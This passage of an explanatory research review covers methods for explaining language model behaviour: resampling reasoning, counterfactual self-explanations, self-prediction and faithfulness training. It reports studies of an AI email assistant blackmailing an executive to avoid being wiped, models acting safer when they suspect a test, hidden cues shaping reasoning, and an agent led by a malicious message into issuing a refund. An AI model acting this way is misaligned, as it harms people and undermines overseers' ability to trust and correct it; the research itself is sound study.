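Two restrictions in the test may have put the tools at a disadvantage. First, the predictor could read activations but not alter them, since altering them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This excluded methods that work by changing a model's internal states. Second, the behaviours all had causes that someone could isolate by editing the prompt, so anyone with query access could have done that instead of using the tools. The tools are most useful for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether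 a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those cases, but they did not test any.

Some researchers argue that such tools are better at suggesting causes than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Opus models descriptions of behaviours from four published cases, leaving out the cause that the natural-language autoencoder had revealed. Both models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that coming up with plausible causes is easier than working out which one is real.

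### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims to train models to make these predictions about themselves. They gave each model a claim about an edit after one of its own responses and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations, so that any improvement could not come from copying a stronger model.

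Both models improved substantially on investigations left out of training, including some with prompts from a different source. They scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts.

The researchers then tried a different kind of task. They added a hint to a question and asked the model whether its answer would change without it. The hint was either the user's own opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute, or a cue to one option in a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's view. The correct reply was "Yes" in half the cases. The published error rates imply these percentages of correct replies:

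| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice cue | 50 | 65 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple-choice cue | 59 | 72 | 79.5 |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered "Yes" and the larger one rarely did. The gains are uneven, but the training data contained no tests designed this way.

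Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Other models read these explanations and tried to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker readers, but stronger readers predicted less accurately with them than with the transcript alone, because the explanations confidently described specific edits and were often wrong about the results.

A model could predict its own behaviour because it has some access to its internal state, or because it has learned from examples, as an outsider could. To test which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then did the same with claims about Llama. A model with privileged knowledge of itself should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither had any advantage. Earlier experiments of this kind, which used only hints, had mixed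 results, and the researchers suggest that an advantage might still appear with more training data.

### Causes missing from the written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out a cause that experiments on the prompt reveal. Karvonen and colleagues found such cases when they ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B in this mode. One prompt asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the explanation. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

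## Resampling a model's reasoning to see which steps matter

Moving a television show to the end of a list tests whether something in the prompt affected the model's answer. Researchers can also test whether a sentence in the model's own reasoning affected its answer. They do this by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point to see the spread of answers it could have produced.

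### Testing one sentence

Suppose the lender's language model now reasons in writing before it refuses, approves or asks for more information. For one application, the fourth sentence of its reasoning is "The debt is high for this income." The investigator gives the model the prompt and the first three sentences and collects 100 continuations, then collects another 100 with the fourth sentence included.

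Some continuations in the first set will make the same point in other words, such as "A debt of 14 is a lot", so they reveal little about what happens without it. To set these aside, the investigator uses software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and discards new fourth sentences that are too similar to the original. With invented counts, the results might be:

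| Continuations | Refuse | Approve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth sentence kept (100) | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth sentence rewritten by the model (100) | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| Only those where the new sentence makes a different point (60) | 30 | 24 | 6 |

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

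importance = Σ *p*(*a*) × ln[*p*(*a*) ÷ *q*(*a*)]

The sum covers every possible answer *a*. Its share of the continuations is *p*(*a*) when the sentence makes a different point and *q*(*a*) when the original sentence is present. In the example, the importance is

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

The estimate would have been only 0.13 if the investigator had kept the 40 continuations that repeat the point. But discarding them leaves fewer answers to count, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate can become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

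### Forks in generated text

Earlier work applied resampling to single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer a question. They then returned to each token of the answer and collected 30 continuations for every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They weighted the final answers by the probability of the text that led to them.

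To answer one question, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. At first its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. When it wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, the most likely answer abruptly changed to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other abrupt changes came at tokens that seem trivial. In one maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

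The frequency of these abrupt changes depended on the task. They appeared in 63% of answers on a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, 43% on a broad knowledge test, 7% on short stories, and 0% on a simple puzzle about coin flips. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found forks at the very start of the reasoning, where an opening such as "Okay" could lead a model to backtrack and check its work, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, forcing the backtracking and checking style improved performance by up to 60%.

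### Plans and second thoughts

A single token often explains little. "Mia", for example, matters only because it begins a false claim. Bogdan and colleagues therefore studied whole sentences. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek, and chose ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences each, and collected 100 continuations at each sentence. Another language model sorted the sentences by function.

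Of the common sentence types, those that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier step, had the highest importance. Calculations and recalled facts had less. In an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, calculations matter most. Bogdan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow almost automatically from an earlier plan.

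In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first took a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

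The same method can measure a sentence's effect on later sentences. In a problem about page numbers, the model calculated a difference of 89 between two counts. Writing that result made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark later that the difference seemed large.

Sentence types ranked similarly for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. A check that blocked the first model's attention to individual sentences produced effects that correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average. Bogdan and colleagues consider that correlation substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure different kinds of influence.

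### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence often doesn't remove its idea. The lender's model may leave out the remark about debt in the fourth sentence but make it in the ninth. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a related difficulty: after an edit to one important step, models could still recover the correct answer from other steps.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling repeatedly. If the idea returns later in a continuation, they resample from the sentence where it returned, and repeat this until it no longer returns. They define the original sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed. A stricter measure of importance uses the same formula, but calculates *p*(*a*) only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

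Suppose 40 of the 60 continuations in the lender example mention the high debt later. The other 20 never mention it, and consist of 4 refusals, 14 approvals and 2 requests for information. Counting only these 20 raises the importance from 0.32 to 1.08. Some of this increase may be misleading, because a model already heading towards approval has less reason to mention the debt, so the answer may partly cause the omission.

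Macar and colleagues applied the stricter measure to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They took 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. Many contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader could easily take for the motive.

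Statements of this kind disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, fewer than any other type of sentence. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, on a scale where a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would give about 0.002. Sentences that planned the blackmail had much higher importance. The ordinary measure had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

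The low figure is fairly convincing because the bias described above would tend to make it too high. But the figure applies to the model's statements about survival, not to the threat of being wiped. The emails announcing the wipe remained in the prompt for every continuation, so they could have influenced the model whether or not it wrote about survival. Macar and colleagues also say that their result doesn't settle whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

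### Hand-written edits and the model's own alternatives

An investigator can also add an idea, for example by inserting "Actually, I'm not sure about this" to see whether doubt prevents the blackmail. In many earlier experiments, researchers wrote the inserted sentences themselves. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with the model's own, which they obtained by resampling the model at the same point and selecting sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

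Hand-written sentences usually changed the rate of blackmail very little, as did sentences taken from other models or other contexts. The model's own alternatives had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The researchers also examined the text immediately after each insertion:

| Response to the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, hand-written | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
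| Ignored, model's own | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Plan changed, hand-written | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Plan changed, model's own | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored hand-written sentences about twice as often as its own, probably because they didn't fit what it had just written. In maths it ignored its own sentences more often, although they still scored slightly higher on average for the size of their effect. Some of the advantage of the model's own sentences may come from being more specific. One of them, "However, that's speculative", objects to a particular plan, while the hand-written doubts could apply to anything.

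### Finding the step that settled the answer

The importance formula doesn't show whether a sentence made the original answer more or less likely. It can also be high when the sentence only shifts probability between other answers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, raise both objections and propose a simpler measure, called advantage:

advantage = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

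If the lender's original answer was a refusal, the remark about debt has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.62 = +0.18. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the chance by more than 0.1 in either direction. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in solutions by Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its thinking mode off.

These steps are hard to find by reading. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance of its final answer did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained language models to spot consequential steps and checked the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest. Of those steps, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with a wrong answer, compared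 with 8% to 16% in correct solutions.

With thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often consequential in correct solutions. The low ranking of calculations in *Thought Anchors* may therefore not hold for every model and measure. Advantage can also miss steps that matter, because a step the model nearly always takes has an advantage close to zero even if the answer depends on it.

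Resampling one step also changes all the steps after it, which can mislead someone looking for the cause of a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a customer-service agent that reads a malicious message, decides to give a refund and then issues it. Resampling an early, irrelevant step can prevent the refund because the agent then makes the decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference. This rule found the right step in an artificial example with a known cause, but Shah did not validate it on real failures.

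In many cases, a model settles on its answer long before its reasoning ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each step and found that it often became stable in a single step. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

### Access and cost

To resample a model's reasoning, an investigator needs the full text of the reasoning and a way to make the model continue from any point in it. People who can only query the leading companies' models often have neither. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see only summaries of the reasoning, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* also describes summaries. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* adds that users cannot supply the start of a response when extended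 thinking is on. Resampling is therefore mostly limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to investigators who have a company's cooperation. Resampling by token also requires token probabilities, which Anthropic's interface does not provide, according to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026).

The method also requires generating a lot of text. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If continuations average half that length, generating 100 at every sentence takes about 30 million tokens for one solution. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cites this as a drawback and proposes a way to measure, without resampling, how earlier parts of the reasoning affect a given later part.

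In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens from two small models answering 100 multiple-choice questions. They confirmed that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. To reduce the number of samples needed, they located abrupt changes and pooled the answers from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was about as accurate as 100 samples without pooling. But at the largest forks, which investigators most want to measure, pooling was slightly worse than using the raw counts.

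### Causes the reasoning does not mention

Even unlimited resampling of the reasoning would not show that the model had written down everything that affected its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's belief that the answer was B. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the start of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and resampled from there.

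The more of this reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The written reasoning affected the answer but did not reveal that there was a hint.

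The researchers found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black woman or a white man, for example. Models rarely mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, but the name affected which other points the reasoning included. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by about 6 percentage points. Across eight résumés, differences in what the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, though this figure comes from a regression, not from resampling.

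A strong enough cue in the prompt can leave a model's written reasoning with almost no effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 stories about personal disputes in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time and only 15% of responses contained such a step. Resampling can show that the written steps made little difference, but the investigator has to edit the prompt to find out what influenced the answer.

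Some causes of a model's behaviour appear in neither its reasoning nor the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews research on whether models behave better when they write that they may be taking a test. One group found that writing this had little effect on behaviour, while another found that it made one model refuse more requests. A third group trained models on documents describing how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without writing anything about being tested, so there was no such sentence to resample.

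## Asking a model what would change its answer

An investigator can also ask the model what affected its answer. The reply is a self-explanation, which is a model's explanation of its own output. Many self-explanations are hard to check, because a sentence like "I gave the debt a lot of weight" doesn't predict any particular output. A counterfactual such as "I would have approved the loan if your savings had been 30" does, so the investigator can check it by querying the model again with savings set to 30. The query has to be in a new conversation, because the earlier answer could influence the new one.

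### Changes that are too large or too small

To judge whether the model's counterfactual is also minimal, the investigator needs to know the nearest input that would have changed the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found this input by using datasets small enough to query in full. In one, a model used a person's age and level of education to guess whether they earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education made 1,920 possible people. The other two datasets contained 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients, each described by four features. Seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified every case, which revealed each model's complete decision boundary.

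The researchers then asked each model how every case would have had to differ to get the other answer. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. Their measure of minimality was

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest valid one.

Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes and savings from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50. The refused applicant's nearest approval has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, at a distance of (8/100 + 4/50 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.05. If the model suggests an income of 100, no debt and savings of 100, its counterfactual is valid but its distance is 0.64. That is an excess of 0.58, and the applicant learns only that the lender approves rich people with no debt.

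The seven models often gave answers like this when the request didn't mention minimality. When it asked for the smallest possible change, they tended to change too little:

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Validity on income data, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Excess distance for o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Exact match with a nearest counterfactual, average of all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |

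With no limit on the change, o3's counterfactuals were valid every time. But when it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. The low excess distances in the last column overstate how well the models did, because they include only valid counterfactuals, and a tiny change works only for cases already close to the boundary. On the income data, about 60% of o3's smallest changes failed to alter its answer. No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

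### Why the models miss the boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes of the invalid counterfactuals. The first was that a model's decision boundary might move between queries, so that a valid counterfactual later appeared invalid. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording.

The models might also have been bad at calculating distances. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, models trained to reason at length were right at least 98% of the time, and the others 58% to 72%. Poor arithmetic may therefore have held back the weaker models, but o3 got every question right.

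The remaining possible cause was that the models could not predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open reasoning model. It calculated distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if another model had made the decision. A prompt that told it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions seemed wrong. This inability to predict their own answers is the most likely of the three causes, although the evidence comes from one model. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

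A valid counterfactual that changes too much is still useful, since an investigator can shrink it with further queries.

### Reversing a film review

Larger models seem to do better with ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to edit the text just enough to reverse its own judgement. The share of edits that worked was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. In the 2025 study, by contrast, Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals.

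The two results may be compatible, because a model needs little self-knowledge to reverse a film review. Replacing "terrible" with "great" is likely to change almost any classifier's answer. A review also has too many possible edits to find the smallest one that works, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how similar the edited text was to the original.

When each model was first asked to name the words behind its judgement, its edits were smaller and more likely to change words people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's judgement less often. The extra step made the explanations look more reasonable, but they were less accurate about the model.

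### Helping an observer predict the model

A model that cannot find its own boundary may still write explanations that help others predict what it will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

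The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Each model gave an answer and an explanation for one case. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases came from real data, which avoids most of the problems with unrealistic inputs.

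Explanations from all 18 models made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Even a perfect explanation could not have brought the NSG to 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Explanations from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave an NSG of 35.6%. An observer who always knew that model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

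The average NSG also depended heavily on the subject, at 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Larger models wrote more helpful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, but its explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

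Despite this example, the wider results give little evidence that models tend to hide social biases. On the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered to the task.

Other tests alter a step in a model's written reasoning and treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was not genuine. This is unfair if the alteration gives the model no reason to change its answer. In one test set, an edit changed "Snow is cold" to "Snow is warm" but left in place a later step saying that sandals make feet cold and wet in snow. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, had a language model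 rate the strength of such edits from 0 to 3, and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. In all four datasets they examined, more than half the edits scored 0 or 1, meaning they were too weak to be expected to change the answer.

### How an explanation can help without locating the boundary

The two studies by Mayne and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because they set different tasks. A model must identify exactly where its answer changes to find a minimal counterfactual. An observer in the later study only had to choose between two answers for one other case, and a rough idea of what mattered was often enough.

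Suppose the lender's model writes "Your income was low, and you didn't have enough savings to make up for it." An observer can predict that the lender would approve the same applicant with savings of 60 and refuse them with savings of 8. The explanation doesn't help the observer predict the decision for savings of 28 or 31, but few cases an observer sees will be that close to the threshold. The researchers also sorted numbers into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so observers never had to predict the effect of a small change within a band.

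The two studies also score failure differently. In one, a counterfactual that stops just short of the boundary is invalid. In the other, an explanation can improve observers' predictions on average while misleading them about some cases. An applicant deciding how much to save needs the exact threshold, and should check the model's own account of it with a query before relying on it.

### The model's reasons compared with attributions

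Explanations in words can also come from outside the model. An investigator can calculate which parts of the input most affected the answer, and then put the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence". Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared such verbalised attributions with reasons that the models wrote themselves. Three small open models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions:

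| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top attribution, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's reasons, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most important sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

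The models' step-by-step reasoning helped most. The short justifications they wrote afterwards helped much less than quoting the most important sentence. Rewording an attribution to make it more fluent removed most of its value.

Some of the benefit of the step-by-step reasoning came from what it revealed about the passage. For example, one model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would not give a founding date for the Eastern office. Information like this would help predict any competent model's answers. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, prediction accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points when they used it to predict Llama's own answers.

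### Does a model know itself better than others do?

The difference between 18.2 and 24.0 could mean that a model has privileged self-knowledge, which is information about itself that an outsider could not get by observing its behaviour. Researchers usually test for this by training the model and an outsider on the same record of the model's behaviour, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Other researchers replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. The 2026 paper takes a middle position, arguing that models do benefit from access to the concepts they have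 learned, but that these experiments don't show that models are aware of how they process information.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for a model predicting its own behavior. They added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions, then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen was also better at predicting the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations, by 64.0% to 54.1%.

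Another of their experiments supports the view that similarity is what matters. They trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did just as well with 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 despite being much larger.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as the hint experiment but found no advantage in predicting the effects of varied prompt edits. The results may differ because Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint by answering the question, while Llama has to guess. Qwen could then do better without knowing how the hint affected it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and colleagues report that Binder and colleagues found no advantage in an experiment with hints.

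The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues approached the question without training. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better in all five families:

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
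| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage was consistent but small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. About nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. The comparison also favours self-explanations, because the other model had not studied the model that observers were trying to predict. It explained its own answer, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

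An outsider who has studied a model's past behaviour may predict its behaviour better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show certain behaviours in tests. When they could read a record of their earlier results, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the models' behaviour from the same records, reached 0.28. The models' best result was 0.24, when they could see the exact test questions.

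### Training a model to explain itself

A model can learn to explain itself better whether or not it has privileged self-knowledge. Before training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the exact effect of removing a hint only 8.9% of the time, because it nearly always predicted that its answer would stay the same. Li and colleagues raised its accuracy to 83.4% by training it on the measured results of many such removals.

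This kind of training can also change the behaviour the model is learning to explain, which makes the examples out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for departing from that behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted a little. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for personal disputes and 63% for requests it might refuse, although its training had included no correct explanations of the new behaviour. Without the penalty, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

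To find out why, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question to another. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model had learned to base its explanations on the same internal states that produced its answers, which queries alone could not have shown.

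### Rewarding agreement between words and actions

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its description of its behaviour matches what it does, without using prepared explanations. They first tested this on a task with a known answer. A model learned to imitate 100 coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, by generating strings of heads and tails. It also learned to state the chances for half of the coins. They then rewarded it for stating chances that matched its own flips for most of the rest. On ten coins whose chances it was never trained to state, the R² between its stated chances and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

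They then applied the method to refusals. Llama 3.1 8B stated its rule for handling a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately responded to a request of that type. A panel of language models scored whether the response followed the rule. Training can improve the score by changing either the rule or the response, and these changes have very different effects.

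When Pres and colleagues trained only the explanations, the NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. They also had another model write requests that Llama should refuse according to its own rule. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. When they trained only the behaviour, the share of attempts to get harmful answers that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the NSG fell to −0.29, which means the explanations were worse than useless to an observer. When they trained both, the NSG was 0.66 and 3.5% of the attempts succeeded.

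A model can also earn this reward with an empty explanation. In early attempts, Llama often learned to write that its principle was "be safe", which is consistent with almost any response. The researchers discouraged this by asking what the model would and would not write, and under what conditions. They also gave the judges conflicting ethical views, so that the judges would tend to disagree about how to apply a vague rule. These measures worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which complied with so many requests that there were few refusals to test its rules against. The researchers expect the method to miss rare behaviours for the same reason.

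### Large gains with planted hints

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They run the model on two related questions and show a second model the reasoning from the first question. If the second model can use this reasoning to predict the original model's answer to the other question, the reasoning counts as a good example. If not, the original model tries to rewrite the reasoning so that the prediction succeeds. They then train the original model to produce more reasoning like the good examples and less like the bad ones.

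In one version, the two questions are identical except for a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The reasoning should mention the cue when it changed the answer and not otherwise. Hase and Potts score this as

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

Training raised this score by about 35 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

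In one example, a user asked whether it was unacceptable to have eaten her husband's last donut, and added that she thought it was acceptable. Before training, the model called it a minor matter and agreed with her. After training, it still deferred to her, but made this clear in its reasoning. It wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and would usually count as unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match her view.

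In the other version, the second question is a more general variation on the first, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Here the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, this gain came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. A fifth dataset showed no gain.

The figures of 35 and 2 exaggerate the contrast because they use different scales. If a model rarely mentions the influence of cues, its score for them starts very low and has plenty of room to improve. But the general task is also harder. A model can explain a cue's effect by adding one sentence that mentions it, and nearly all attempts to rewrite its reasoning succeeded. Explaining its answer to a different question requires showing how it reasons about the subject, and at most 70% to 80% of those rewrites succeeded.

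Training also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and general questions. They suggest that training may need a wide variety of examples, which fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that training on varied prompt edits also improved predictions about hints.

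## Whether these explanations help people

A second model can often use an explanation to predict the first model's answers, but people may be less able to do so. Experiments with human participants measure four main outcomes: how satisfying or trustworthy participants find an explanation, how well they predict the model's answers, how good their own decisions are when the model helps, and whether their reliance on the model is warranted. Warranted reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that improves one of these outcomes may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

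### Predicting the model

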